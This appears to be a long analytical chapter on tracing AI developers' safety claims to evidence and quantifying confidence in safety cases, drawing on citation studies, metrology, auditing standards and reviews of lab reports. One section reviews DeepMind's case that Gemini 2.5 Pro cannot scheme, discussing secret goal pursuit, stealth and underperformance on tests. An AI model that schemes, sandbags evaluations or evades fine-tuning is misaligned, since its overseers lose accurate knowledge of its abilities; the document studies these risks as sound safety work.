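Greenberg searched 766 papers and found 242 with statements about the belief, backed by 675 citations. He sorted the papers by whether they contained original data relevant to the belief, and the citations by whether they supported it, criticised it or were neutral. A second investigator checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data. Greenberg then drew a "claim-specific citation network", a map of who cites whom on one claim. An ordinary citation count was not enough because researchers may cite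 a paper for something unrelated to the belief.

He compared ten papers with original data. Four supported the belief, all from one laboratory, and two of these probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of the six, independent laboratories had examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers. The laboratory behind them had also written two of the six critical papers. It never cited one of those two again, though it cited other data papers 104 times.

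The network contained 220,553 chains of citations supporting the belief and 28 opposing it. The number of chains can grow without any new experiments. If 50 chains lead from a review paper to earlier work, ten new papers that cite the review add 500 more. Greenberg found that 63% of all chains ran through one review and 95% through four reviews from the same research group.

Some citations changed the claim. Three papers cited a study as confirming the belief, although it had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients. Over the next ten years, these three citations grew into 7,848 citation chains. Other authors cited the hypothesis that β amyloid appears before other damage as if it were a fact. Nine of the 37 citations for this point were what Greenberg calls "dead end citations", which led to papers that did not address it. He also obtained nine successful grant proposals and found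 biased or distorted citations in eight.

When Greenberg added the missing criticism to a simulated version of the network, five of the six critical papers became authorities. This doesn't prove the belief false, because he studied how people came to hold it and ran no experiments on the disease. He also had to interpret what each author meant. But other researchers have found the same pattern in research on lung surgery. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of 51 studies in which authors with shared beliefs mostly cited one another, while an article that questioned the operation received two citations.

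An AI developer's chain is usually much shorter, but Greenberg's first step, sorting documents by whether their authors collected any data, is just as useful there. It may show that a large set of reports contains only one or two tests.

### Unbroken chains of calibrations

Measurement laboratories build their chains in advance. They call a result traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, and each calibration adds to the stated uncertainty. A shopkeeper checks a scale with a test weight, a calibration laboratory compares that weight with a better one, and a national institute compares the better one with the national standard. If the uncertainties u₁, u₂ and u₃ of the three comparisons are independent, the total is

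u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

If the calibration steps between the national standard and a shop's scale have uncertainties of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4 grams, the scale has a total uncertainty of about 0.51 grams. Each step can only add uncertainty. In a chain of claims, however, the stated uncertainty often shrinks with each rewrite, so the board, which is furthest from the evidence, reads the most confident version.

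Most AI tests have no equivalent of the national standard, because nobody has defined a unit of dangerous ability. METR's time horizon comes closer than most measures. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays people to do many of the tasks and records their times. But in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest were estimated. The uncertainty in such estimates is large, though METR reports it. According to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of them fall within a factor of four of the true length.

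Traceability also doesn't establish whether someone measured the right thing. For example, a perfectly calibrated scale gives a parcel's weight accurately but doesn't show what is inside.

### Provenance records and signatures

PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, gives computers a common vocabulary for recording where a document came from. Its three main terms are entity (a thing such as a log or report), activity (something that uses or produces entities) and agent (whoever bears responsibility). In the biology example, the system card is an entity, writing it was an activity that used the engineer's summary, and the writer was the agent. If people have filled in these records, a program can follow them from the board paper to the log in seconds.

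PROV normally links whole documents, but tracing a claim requires links between sentences. *Micropublications*, which builds on Greenberg's work, proposes a format for attaching supporting statements, data and methods to each claim in a biomedical paper. AI developers have no established equivalent. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) notes that the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 cover what an organisation should document, but provide no way to connect a single AI-generated claim to its evidence. A certified company may therefore be unable to explain what evidence a particular sentence was based on.

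A signed attestation adds proof of who made a statement. The signer's software computes a short fingerprint of the text and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if one character of the text has changed. If the test engineer had signed the sentence about 188 requests, nobody could have altered it later and passed it off as the engineer's words.

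The signature would not have stopped the next writer from leaving out "each sent once" and signing a new sentence. It also doesn't prove that the statement is true or that the signer read anything first. QinetiQ could have put a valid digital signature on the Nimrod safety case without opening any reports. An attestation is more useful if the signer lists what they examined, because a tracer can then compare that list with the evidence the claim needs.

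### What reporting standards ask for

Reporting standards are meant to get developers to record details before someone tracing a claim needs them. Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, which cover the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who ran it, what access they had and who reviewed it.

STREAM covers the tests themselves. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew it up in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat, the construction and scoring of the test, the effort to get the model's best performance, the results, the comparison with human performance, and the interpretation. The last group covers what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements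 over their meaning. The first version applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard. Because some criteria are alternatives, there were 23 to compare. Eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were only partly met. No report met the other seven, which included giving full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities and stating what would falsify the conclusion. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they scored most tests independently before comparing results, and they invited the companies to object.

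Like audit cards, STREAM rates only the reporting. In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) suggests rating every claim twice, once for how well the document supports it and once for how much confidence the evidence deserves. A clear report built on secret tests might score high on the first rating and low on the second.

### What outsiders find

Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found that developers published test scores and concluded that their models were safe enough, but mostly didn't explain how the scores supported that conclusion. For example, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain why these scores put o3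 below that threshold or what score would have put it above.

The scores could depend heavily on choices that few readers would notice. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. On one set of cyber tests, other researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100% by giving the model better support. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown this.

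A caveat can also disappear between one system card and the next. In the Claude Sonnet 3.7 card, Anthropic wrote that it no longer considered a certain biology test valid for ruling out danger. According to Stein-Perlman, it did not mention this for Claude 4. Someone tracing the claim who read only the newer card would not have known to ask whether the test was valid.

Reed and colleagues found a similar problem with a virology test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress, but OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When the test's makers used their recommended format, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

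Labels can hide mixed results too. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, traced the "Medium" rating that OpenAI gave GPT-4o for persuasion. The model's voice was rated low risk, and its text had only "marginally" crossed from low to medium. OpenAI chose the more cautious rating, but someone who saw only the label would think the evidence was more uniform than it was.

Some readers thought Stein-Perlman was too harsh. One argued that high thresholds were defensible because test scores are a poor measure of how useful a model is in real work. This may be right, but the developer should then make that argument itself so that others can check it. Stein-Perlman thought explaining the results "should be easy", and that better testing and real accountability would take more effort.

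Developers have since committed to explaining more. Samadi's survey of their 2026 policies notes that Google DeepMind now connects capability levels to safety cases and an assessment of the risk left after safeguards. Anthropic's policy calls for risk reports that set out the threats, evidence, safeguards and remaining risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that companies that sign the EU's code of practice must use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities, which addresses one of Stein-Perlman's main complaints.

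These changes make arguments easier to trace but don't necessarily make them sound. METR could identify the weak points in Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 largely because Anthropic had written the case down. Anthropic also admits that it cannot yet specify in advance exactly which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it is still partly unclear what would change its mind.

Outside measurements can test a claim even when its chain is closed. The developer of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, placed its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The US government's evaluators at CAISI tested it on their own new software benchmark, where it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. They agreed with the developer that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding.

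### Sending a correction forward

When someone corrects a piece of evidence, the correction has to reach every document that used the old version. METR's correction of its time horizons in March 2026 shows why this is difficult.

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results. The probability that the model completes a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

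where h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's software was supposed to find the values of h and β that best fitted the data. By mistake, it also penalised steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve stays above 50% for longer, so their time horizons came out too high.

METR fixed the mistake on 3 March, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The new figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. METR had added this model on 20 February, according to its web page of current figures, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so people had eleven days to copy the old number.

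The error was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published, which is often a factor of two in either direction. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would have changed the Opus 4.6 result more than the error did, to 7 hours 11 minutes. But people who copy a number often omit its uncertainty. In a METR note (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors complained that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

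METR handled the correction well. It added a dated entry to the page's list of updates, published its code and data, and explained the mistake in detail on 20 March. But a list of updates reaches only people who return to the page, so someone who had put the old figure into a slide in February would probably not have heard about the correction.

Suppose a time horizon falls from 15 hours to 12, and a developer requires an extra review for any model above 14 hours. The documents in this table are invented.

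| Document | How it used the old figure | What the correction requires |
|---|---|---|
| System card | "The time horizon is about 15 hours." | A new number |
| Risk report | "The model is above our 14-hour limit, so we will carry out an extra review." | A new decision |
| Board summary | "Because of the model's abilities, an extra review is under way." | A new sentence |
| Newsletter | "The model can often do tasks that take people more than 8 hours." | Nothing |

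Searching for "15 hours" would find only the system card, because the risk report gives the limit but not the figure, and the board summary contains no number. To find the other two documents, the developer needs a record of which documents depend on which. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* provides a simple model, because it can store each citation in both directions, as "cites" and "is cited by". PROV has terms for marking one document as a revision of another, or as no longer valid.

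Each document also needs an owner who receives the correction and replies that the text still holds, has changed or is withdrawn. The correction is complete only when the owner of the top claim has replied. For example, Anthropic told METR about the missing survey answer, but no corrected Risk Report has turned up.

Developers can also state in advance when a finding will expire, perhaps after further training or a change in how people use the model. None of the 20 evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues examined did this, and only five offered readers a way to send feedback or corrections. Old claims can last a long time when nobody has a duty to update them. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* argues that once a claim is established in academic debate, citations that affirm it counteract its critics' efforts.

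### Cost, confidentiality and conversation

Tracing takes time, and Staufer and colleagues concede that fuller reporting is a burden on evaluators, who often have too little time already. Small organisations would find it hardest. But much of the work comes from reconstructing a chain afterwards. A writer with the source open can fill in one row of the table in a few minutes, while someone tracing the claim a year later may need days to find the same source. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template, and Reed and colleagues note that developers could fill some gaps by copying a few details from a benchmark's original paper.

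An auditor doesn't have to trace every sentence. If 7.2% of links had no support, a random check of 20 would find at least one of them 78% of the time. Software can also do part of the work. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026), researchers audited a project that their own AI research system had carried out. They traced 47 of the project's 49 claims about what the code did to records of the code running. Of 43 claims about earlier research, one did not match its source and four could not be verified. The system was designed for auditing, so ordinary company documents would probably give worse results.

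Confidentiality is a stronger objection. A developer can't publish detailed questions about making a pathogen, and transcripts may contain customers' data. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishing that party's statement. The developer can also publish a cryptographic hash of the secret log so that an auditor can later confirm that nobody has changed the log.

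The public then has to trust the third party, whose statement is one more endorsement to trace. Samadi would give partial credit for a redaction if the developer explains what it withheld and why, but little or none for work the developer doesn't mention. A tracer should distinguish explained redactions from omissions. *ES-Trace* (2026), a study of how developers of code-writing models report on ethical sourcing, warns that a detail missing from a model card may appear in a document the card links to.

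Some links exist only in conversation. Senior managers heard the verdict on Columbia's wing in a short spoken summary, and METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's talks with the five staff members. A developer needs a record only of conversations that a later document relies on. Recording every conversation would be intrusive, and people might stop voicing half-formed doubts or voice them only where nobody takes notes. After the call in the biology example, the head of safety could have written two sentences on what the consultant had seen and concluded, and asked the consultant to confirm them.

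If nobody made a note, the tracer can ask each person separately what they said and heard. Their memories may have changed, especially if they now know how things turned out, so this is weaker evidence than a note from the time. If they disagree or can't remember, the link remains untraced, and the top claim has to be judged without it.

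## Calculating confidence in the whole argument

Someone who has traced a top claim to its evidence still has to decide how much to believe it. The claim usually depends on many parts, and the support for each may be good but imperfect. Since the 1990s, safety engineers have proposed ways to calculate confidence in the top claim from the doubts about its parts, and researchers have recently tried some of these methods on AI.

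### Claims, arguments and evidence

The claims-arguments-evidence notation (CAE) sets out a safety case as a tree. Claims are statements about the system or its surroundings, and evidence is the data at the bottom. An argument explains why the items below it support the claim above. A side-claim states a condition that must hold for the argument to work.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented example of an AI system that might help someone carry out a new kind of cyberattack.

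| Part of the tree | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | After a new kind of attack, the developer detects it and takes the AI system offline within 7 days. |
| Subclaim 1 | Monitoring detects the attack within 1 day. |
| Subclaim 2 | Staff update the safety case within 5 days of detection. |
| Subclaim 3 | The developer takes the system offline within 1 day of the top safety claim becoming false. |
| Side-claim | These steps follow one another without delay. |
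| Evidence for subclaim 3 | A successful test of the emergency shutdown |
| Side-claim for that evidence | The test resembled real conditions. |

The total of 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 is correct only if there is no wait between steps. A writer could easily leave that condition out of ordinary prose, but in CAE it has its own box, so a reviewer can ask whether a weekend would cause a delay.

### Twelve claims at 98%

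Suppose a top claim needs twelve subclaims to be true, and the assessor is 98% confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the assessor can multiply:

0.98¹² = 0.78

Confidence in the top claim is therefore 78%. If the assessor doesn't know how the subclaims depend on one another, adding the doubts gives a minimum:

1 − (12 × 0.02) = 0.76

An example with 100 equally likely situations shows why this "sum of doubts" needs no assumption about dependence. Each of the twelve subclaims is false in two situations. At worst, no two subclaims fail in the same situation, so at least one fails in 24 situations and confidence is 76%. At best, all twelve fail in the same two situations, and confidence is 98%.

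Dependence raises confidence in the whole argument when every claim is necessary, because the argument fails in fewer situations if its claims tend to fail together. It lowers confidence when several reports support the same claim, as with the ten reports that shared an assumption. An assessor has to know which structure an argument has before they can tell whether a shared source strengthens or weakens it.

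### Networks that show shared causes

Unlike either rule, a Bayesian belief network represents why claims might fail together. Each node in the diagram stands for something uncertain, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first affects how likely the second is. The assessor fills in a table of probabilities for each node, and software calculates what any observation implies for the probabilities of the other nodes.

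*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives an example about software testing. Programmers write the software from a specification, and testers use the same specification to write the answer key for the tests.

| | If the specification is right (99%) | If it is wrong (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| The software is correct | 99% | 50% |
| The answer key is correct | 95% | 2% |

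Faulty software passes its tests 5% of the time when the answer key is correct and 30% of the time when the key is wrong. Overall, it passes about 14% of the time, compared with about 6% if faults in the software and the key were unrelated. The rate is higher because a wrong specification can introduce the same mistake into both, in which case the tests don't catch it.

Bloomfield and Rushby report 33%, from a fuller version of the network with a node for how testable the specification is. But the inputs they print for that version also give 14%. To get 33%, the 30% in the last table of probabilities would have to be about 86%. They say they plucked the numbers from the air, so the slip doesn't affect their point. It does show a weakness of such networks, since a reader who sees only the output cannot tell that an input is wrong.

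Networks also take more work than the simple rules. A node with twelve yes-or-no causes can need a table of 4,096 rows. A CAE tree doesn't record which subclaims share a cause, so no program can derive the network from it, and a person has to identify the shared causes and draw the arrows.

### Recorded reasons for doubt

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. It may be evidence against the claim, a doubt about the quality of the supporting evidence, or an objection that the evidence, even if good, doesn't support the claim. In the seven-day example, one defeater is that past attackers have gone undetected for weeks. Another is that executives under pressure to keep a product online may not follow the shutdown procedure, however well the test went.

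Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a method for building and judging safety cases that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The safety case records each defeater and how the developer dealt with it. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence from four perspectives: whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, how well it has survived a deliberate search for objections, and what risks remain.

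Until someone refutes or otherwise deals with a defeater, the claim it concerns counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. One open defeater therefore blocks the conclusion, however high the other numbers are. Under this rule, nobody could have used the Nimrod safety case to conclude that the aircraft was safe, because 40% of its hazards were still open.

A developer can also accept a minor doubt as a residual risk. This is the easiest part of the method to abuse, because a team in a hurry can call a serious objection minor. Bloomfield and Rushby require assessors to assess the risk and want them to consider the total as well as each doubt, since ten minor doubts might be acceptable where a hundred would not. But as Barrett and colleagues point out, Assurance 2.0 contains no procedure for assessing the risk. The assessment is especially hard for new kinds of attack, whose harm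 nobody can yet describe.

### Assurance 2.0 and frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues, who worked in a programme run by Arcadia Impact, applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a published template for AI safety cases. The template is for an "inability" argument: that a model is safe because it can't cause the harm in question.

They gave the seven-day claim made-up but plausible inputs. Confidence in the subclaims, given their evidence, was 60%, 90% and 80%, and the four side-claims had values between 70% and 90%. Multiplying all seven numbers gives 17%. The doubts add up to 150%, so the other rule gives a minimum of zero. To reach 95% for this small fragment, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every one of the seven elements under either rule. A complete safety case has many more elements, and 95% might still be too low where a failure could be catastrophic. (Barrett and colleagues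 describe the sum of doubts as assuming independence, but the minimum holds without it.)

#### A panel of language models

Many of the inputs are forecasts, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable product. Forecasters often answer such questions with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they used 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 roles such as economist or policy analyst. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

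On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's own forecasts. The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold up. It gave 19% for the possibility that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, and 62% to 73% for each of the other seven. When Barrett and colleagues ran the whole process ten times, the estimates typically varied by 4 to 7 points.

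Barrett and colleagues value the panel mainly because others can reproduce its results. That is useful to an auditor, but 50 copies of one model can share a mistake, whatever roles they play. The narrow spread of the seven higher estimates might also mean that the model had little basis for telling the defeaters apart. For now, Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts, perhaps with help from models.

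#### Which doubt to tackle first

Barrett and colleagues also propose an order for investigating defeaters. Those that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the largest changes. The team scores each of the rest by adding the probability that the defeater is valid to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then dividing the sum by the effort needed. In the seven-day example, the defeater about undetected attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38 and the one about pressure on executives scores (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85, so the team would investigate undetected attacks first.

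The gain in confidence hardly affects these scores because it is much smaller than the probability. A team can give the gain more weight. Barrett and colleagues advise testing whether different weights change the order.

One recommendation is to give executives a diagram that shows the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of expert agreement beside the calculated confidence. A board member could then see, for example, that the evidence was good but the argument was weak.

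#### Why thorough cases score lower

Under both simple rules, adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the total. Suppose the developer with twelve subclaims notices a thirteenth thing that could go wrong and is 98% confident that it won't. Multiplying now gives 77% instead of 78%, although the danger already existed. A rival who never thought of it keeps the 78%. A regulator that required a minimum score would therefore reward developers for leaving possible problems out of their arguments.

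Assessors can raise the result by hand to give credit for thoroughness, but Barrett and colleagues concede that these adjustments are subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending the two rules for general use and now choose a rule according to how the subclaims relate to one another. Their summary applies several rules to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

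| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, with unknown dependence | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | Multiply | 61% |
| All are necessary, and each builds on the one before | Multiply, with later estimates that assume the earlier steps succeeded | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | Average | 85% |
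| All support the same claim, with complete overlap | Take the highest | 90% |
| All support the same claim independently | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

This removes the automatic penalty for extra evidence, but the result depends heavily on the choice of rule. An assessor who treats three necessary conditions as three independent lines of support raises the confidence from 61% to 99.7% without any new evidence, and a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot detect the error.

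Bloomfield and Rushby guard against this by requiring a side-claim that the lines of support are independent. If testing gives 95% confidence and a separate analysis of the code gives 90%, the two together give 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% sure that the two methods are different enough, the combined confidence falls to just under 90%, lower than for testing alone. For the seven-day claim, they still multiply the confidence in each step, because each step depends on the success of the one before.

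### Google DeepMind's safety case

In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Doing so would require both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked these abilities.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument with Assurance 2.0. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. To avoid groupthink, each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. The team then checked the logic, worked out for itself how the model could cause harm,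 weighed the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case is inadequate.

Many of the gaps concerned what the top claim meant. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. They could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to a few teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It was also unclear whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research.

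One gap is a misstatement of support, which tracing can reveal. DeepMind's argument depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind labelled the support for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems to employees, with no formal threat model or worked examples.

The reviewers also found evidence against the premise. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, and both incidents were accidents. But if a harmful change can get past ordinary controls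 by accident, someone might not need exceptional stealth to make one on purpose.

The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model was trying its best on the tests. It had listed several defeaters but had neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

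The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a release decision, which may be unfair to a research paper. Their review also wasn't a neutral test of Assurance 2.0, since Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped create the method. They praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, without which they could not have done the work.

They never calculated a confidence figure because the argument still had open defeaters, the items of evidence overlapped, and any probabilities would have been highly subjective. Two members weighed the evidence with formal measures. They found that doing so made them examine it from different angles, but that the resulting values were not directly useful.

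### False precision

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, had already given reasons for such caution. Working at NASA, they looked for cases in which each of twelve proposed methods gave an implausible answer, and found such cases for nine. For the other three, they had no suitable worked example to start from, so the lack of a counterexample is not evidence that those methods are reliable.

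In some methods, a large amount of good evidence masked a serious gap. Averaging has this fault, since nineteen subclaims at 99% and one at 10% still average about 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby describe another of the counterexamples, in which the assessor's confidence in the list of hazards fell from 85% to 0.01%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. An assessor who is almost certain that the hazard list is inadequate can hardly be confident in a safety argument based on it.

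Graydon and Holloway found little evidence that any of the methods worked. Most proposers had offered one example with a plausible result. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, but apparently used the same data to set up the method and to test it. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its approach would lead to more accurate assessments, but the survey did not test whether it would. Graydon and Holloway worried that the appearance of rigour would lead decision-makers to trust a bad number. Many practitioners seem to agree. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 had a negative view of quantified confidence and one had a positive view.

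Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an assessor should calculate confidence only after the argument has passed the logical checks and someone has dealt with its defeaters. A hazard list at 0.01% would fail before the calculation. They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials understood "fair chance" differently. But they acknowledge that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates while engineers had serious doubts that the numbers didn't reflect.

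This answers the particular counterexamples well, but it doesn't establish that real assessors would get trustworthy figures, because Bloomfield and Rushby also rely on worked examples. They claim, more modestly, that the figures help people compare arguments and decide where more work would do the most good.

The seven-day example supports this use. If better evidence raised confidence in detection from 60% to 85%, the overall result would rise from 17% to 25%. Raising confidence in the shutdown from 80% to 90% would raise it only to 20%. Nobody should release a model because of the 17% or the 25%, but the comparison suggests improving detection first. The comparison is also more reliable than the total because, when the assessor multiplies the inputs, an error in any of the other five changes both results by the same proportion and doesn't affect which is higher.

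### Misstatements already in the inputs

The order is still wrong if someone has misstated one of the inputs. If a report described detection as 90% reliable when the evidence supported 60%, the weakest link would look like one of the strongest.

Small overstatements also add up. Suppose the evidence supports 96% confidence in each of the twelve subclaims, but dropped caveats have raised every figure to 98%. Multiplying the figures then gives 78% instead of 61%, an error of 17 points. Adding the doubts gives a minimum of 76% instead of 52%, an error of 24 points. This minimum holds however the subclaims depend on each other, but only if the inputs are right.

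| Method | What happens to a misstatement in the inputs |
|---|---|
| Multiplying or adding doubts | It passes into the result, and similar misstatements accumulate. |
| Bayesian belief network | It usually passes into the result. A very surprising observation may prompt someone to recheck the inputs, but a missing arrow can hide a shared cause. |
| Panel of language models | The panel works from the description it receives, so a misleading description leads to a misleading estimate. |
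| Defeaters | A reviewer can record the misstatement and block the claim, but has to notice it first. |
| Outside review | Reviewers can compare labels with contents, as they did for DeepMind, but cannot check records they don't receive. |

An assessor can also allow for errors that nobody has found. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a formula for this:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

Here P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, R₁ is the risk of a serious incident if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose R₁ is 1 in 10,000, R₂ is 1 in 100, and the assessor is 95% confident in the argument. The overall risk is then about 6 in 10,000, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Proving that R₁ is zero would lower the total only to 5 in 10,000, while raising confidence in the argument from 95% to 99% would lower it to about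 2 in 10,000.

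## Auditing the total of many small misstatements

A reviewer who finds several misstatements in a chain of claims must decide whether their combined effect matters. Financial auditors face the same question in every audit. A large company makes millions of accounting entries, and some are always slightly wrong. Correcting all of them would cost more than it is worth, but ignoring every small error could leave a large total error in the accounts. Auditing standards therefore cover which errors to record, how to judge their total effect and who must correct them.

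### Materiality and the running list

In accounting, a misstatement is material if it would probably have influenced the judgement of a reasonable person relying on the accounts. Auditors express this threshold as an amount of money when they plan the audit. The British rules for smaller errors are in *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), or ISA 450. It is issued by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, and builds on the international standard.

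Under ISA 450, auditors keep a running list of every misstatement they find, except those that are "clearly trivial", meaning far smaller than the limit for materiality. If that limit is £5 million, an auditor might treat anything below £250,000 as trivial. An error of £1 million is too small to be material by itself, but it goes on the list because six like it would exceed the limit.

The list can include factual, judgemental and projected misstatements. A factual misstatement is one that nobody disputes, such as an invoice entered twice. A judgemental misstatement is a choice by the company's managers that the auditor considers unreasonable, such as an optimistic guess about which customers will pay. A projected misstatement applies the error rate in a sample to all the records the sample came from. If a £100,000 sample of stock records contains £2,000 of errors, the projection for the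 full £10 million of stock is £200,000.

The auditor asks the managers to correct everything on the list, including the small items. If they refuse, the auditor has to find out why. The auditor then judges the remaining misstatements individually and together, and reports them to the board. The managers, and where appropriate the directors, have to state in writing whether they believe the remaining misstatements are immaterial, with a summary attached, so directors who sign can't easily claim later that they weren't told.

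Auditors also have to think about errors they haven't found. If the total on the list approaches the limit, undetected errors could push the real total past it, so the auditor considers doing more work. If even one error came from a faulty control or an assumption that the company used widely, there are probably others like it.

Errors that offset each other in one figure can still distort another. If a company overstates both its sales and its costs by £20 million, its reported profit is right, but its reported sales growth is wrong.

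### Small errors that still count

Many American companies and auditors once treated any error below 5% as immaterial. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) rejected this as a rule but accepted it as a first step. In its example, a company's misstatements together overstated its income by 4%, which could still be material if, for instance, they turned a loss into a profit, hid a change in a trend or triggered the managers' bonuses.

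A deliberate misstatement isn't automatically material, but intent also matters, because managers who overstate profits by just under 5% presumably believe that investors will care about the difference. A deliberate misstatement can also break the US law on keeping accurate books, even if it is immaterial. The staff consider the cost of a correction when judging whether a company acted reasonably, so a company will find it hard to justify leaving an error that it could fix quickly and cheaply. The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a formal rule of the Commission.

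### Ten parts and one limit

This problem also arises in auditing a group of companies, which resembles a chain of claims. Different auditors examine the subsidiaries, and each may find only small errors that together would be material. Accountants call this aggregation risk. *Group auditing nine key changes for auditors*, published by ICAEW, the professional body for accountants in England and Wales, defines it as the risk that total uncorrected and undetected misstatements exceed the limit for the group.

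Suppose an auditor can tolerate a total error of 100 in a group with ten equal parts. If all the errors are in the same direction, they add up in full, and the limit for each part is 100/10 = 10. If they are independent and equally likely to be in either direction, they partly cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of the number of parts, and the limit for each part is 100/√10, or about 32.

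The limit of 10 guarantees that the total stays within 100, whereas the limit of 32 relies on random errors partly cancelling out. If each error follows a bell curve and stays within 32 in 95% of cases, the total stays within 100 just as often. But if the errors all lean the same way, the total could reach 320.

Most real cases lie somewhere between these two. If T is the total tolerance, n the number of parts and r the correlation between any two errors, the limit for each part is

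L = T / √(n + n(n − 1)r)

| Correlation between errors | Limit for each of ten parts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 13 |
| 1 | 10 |

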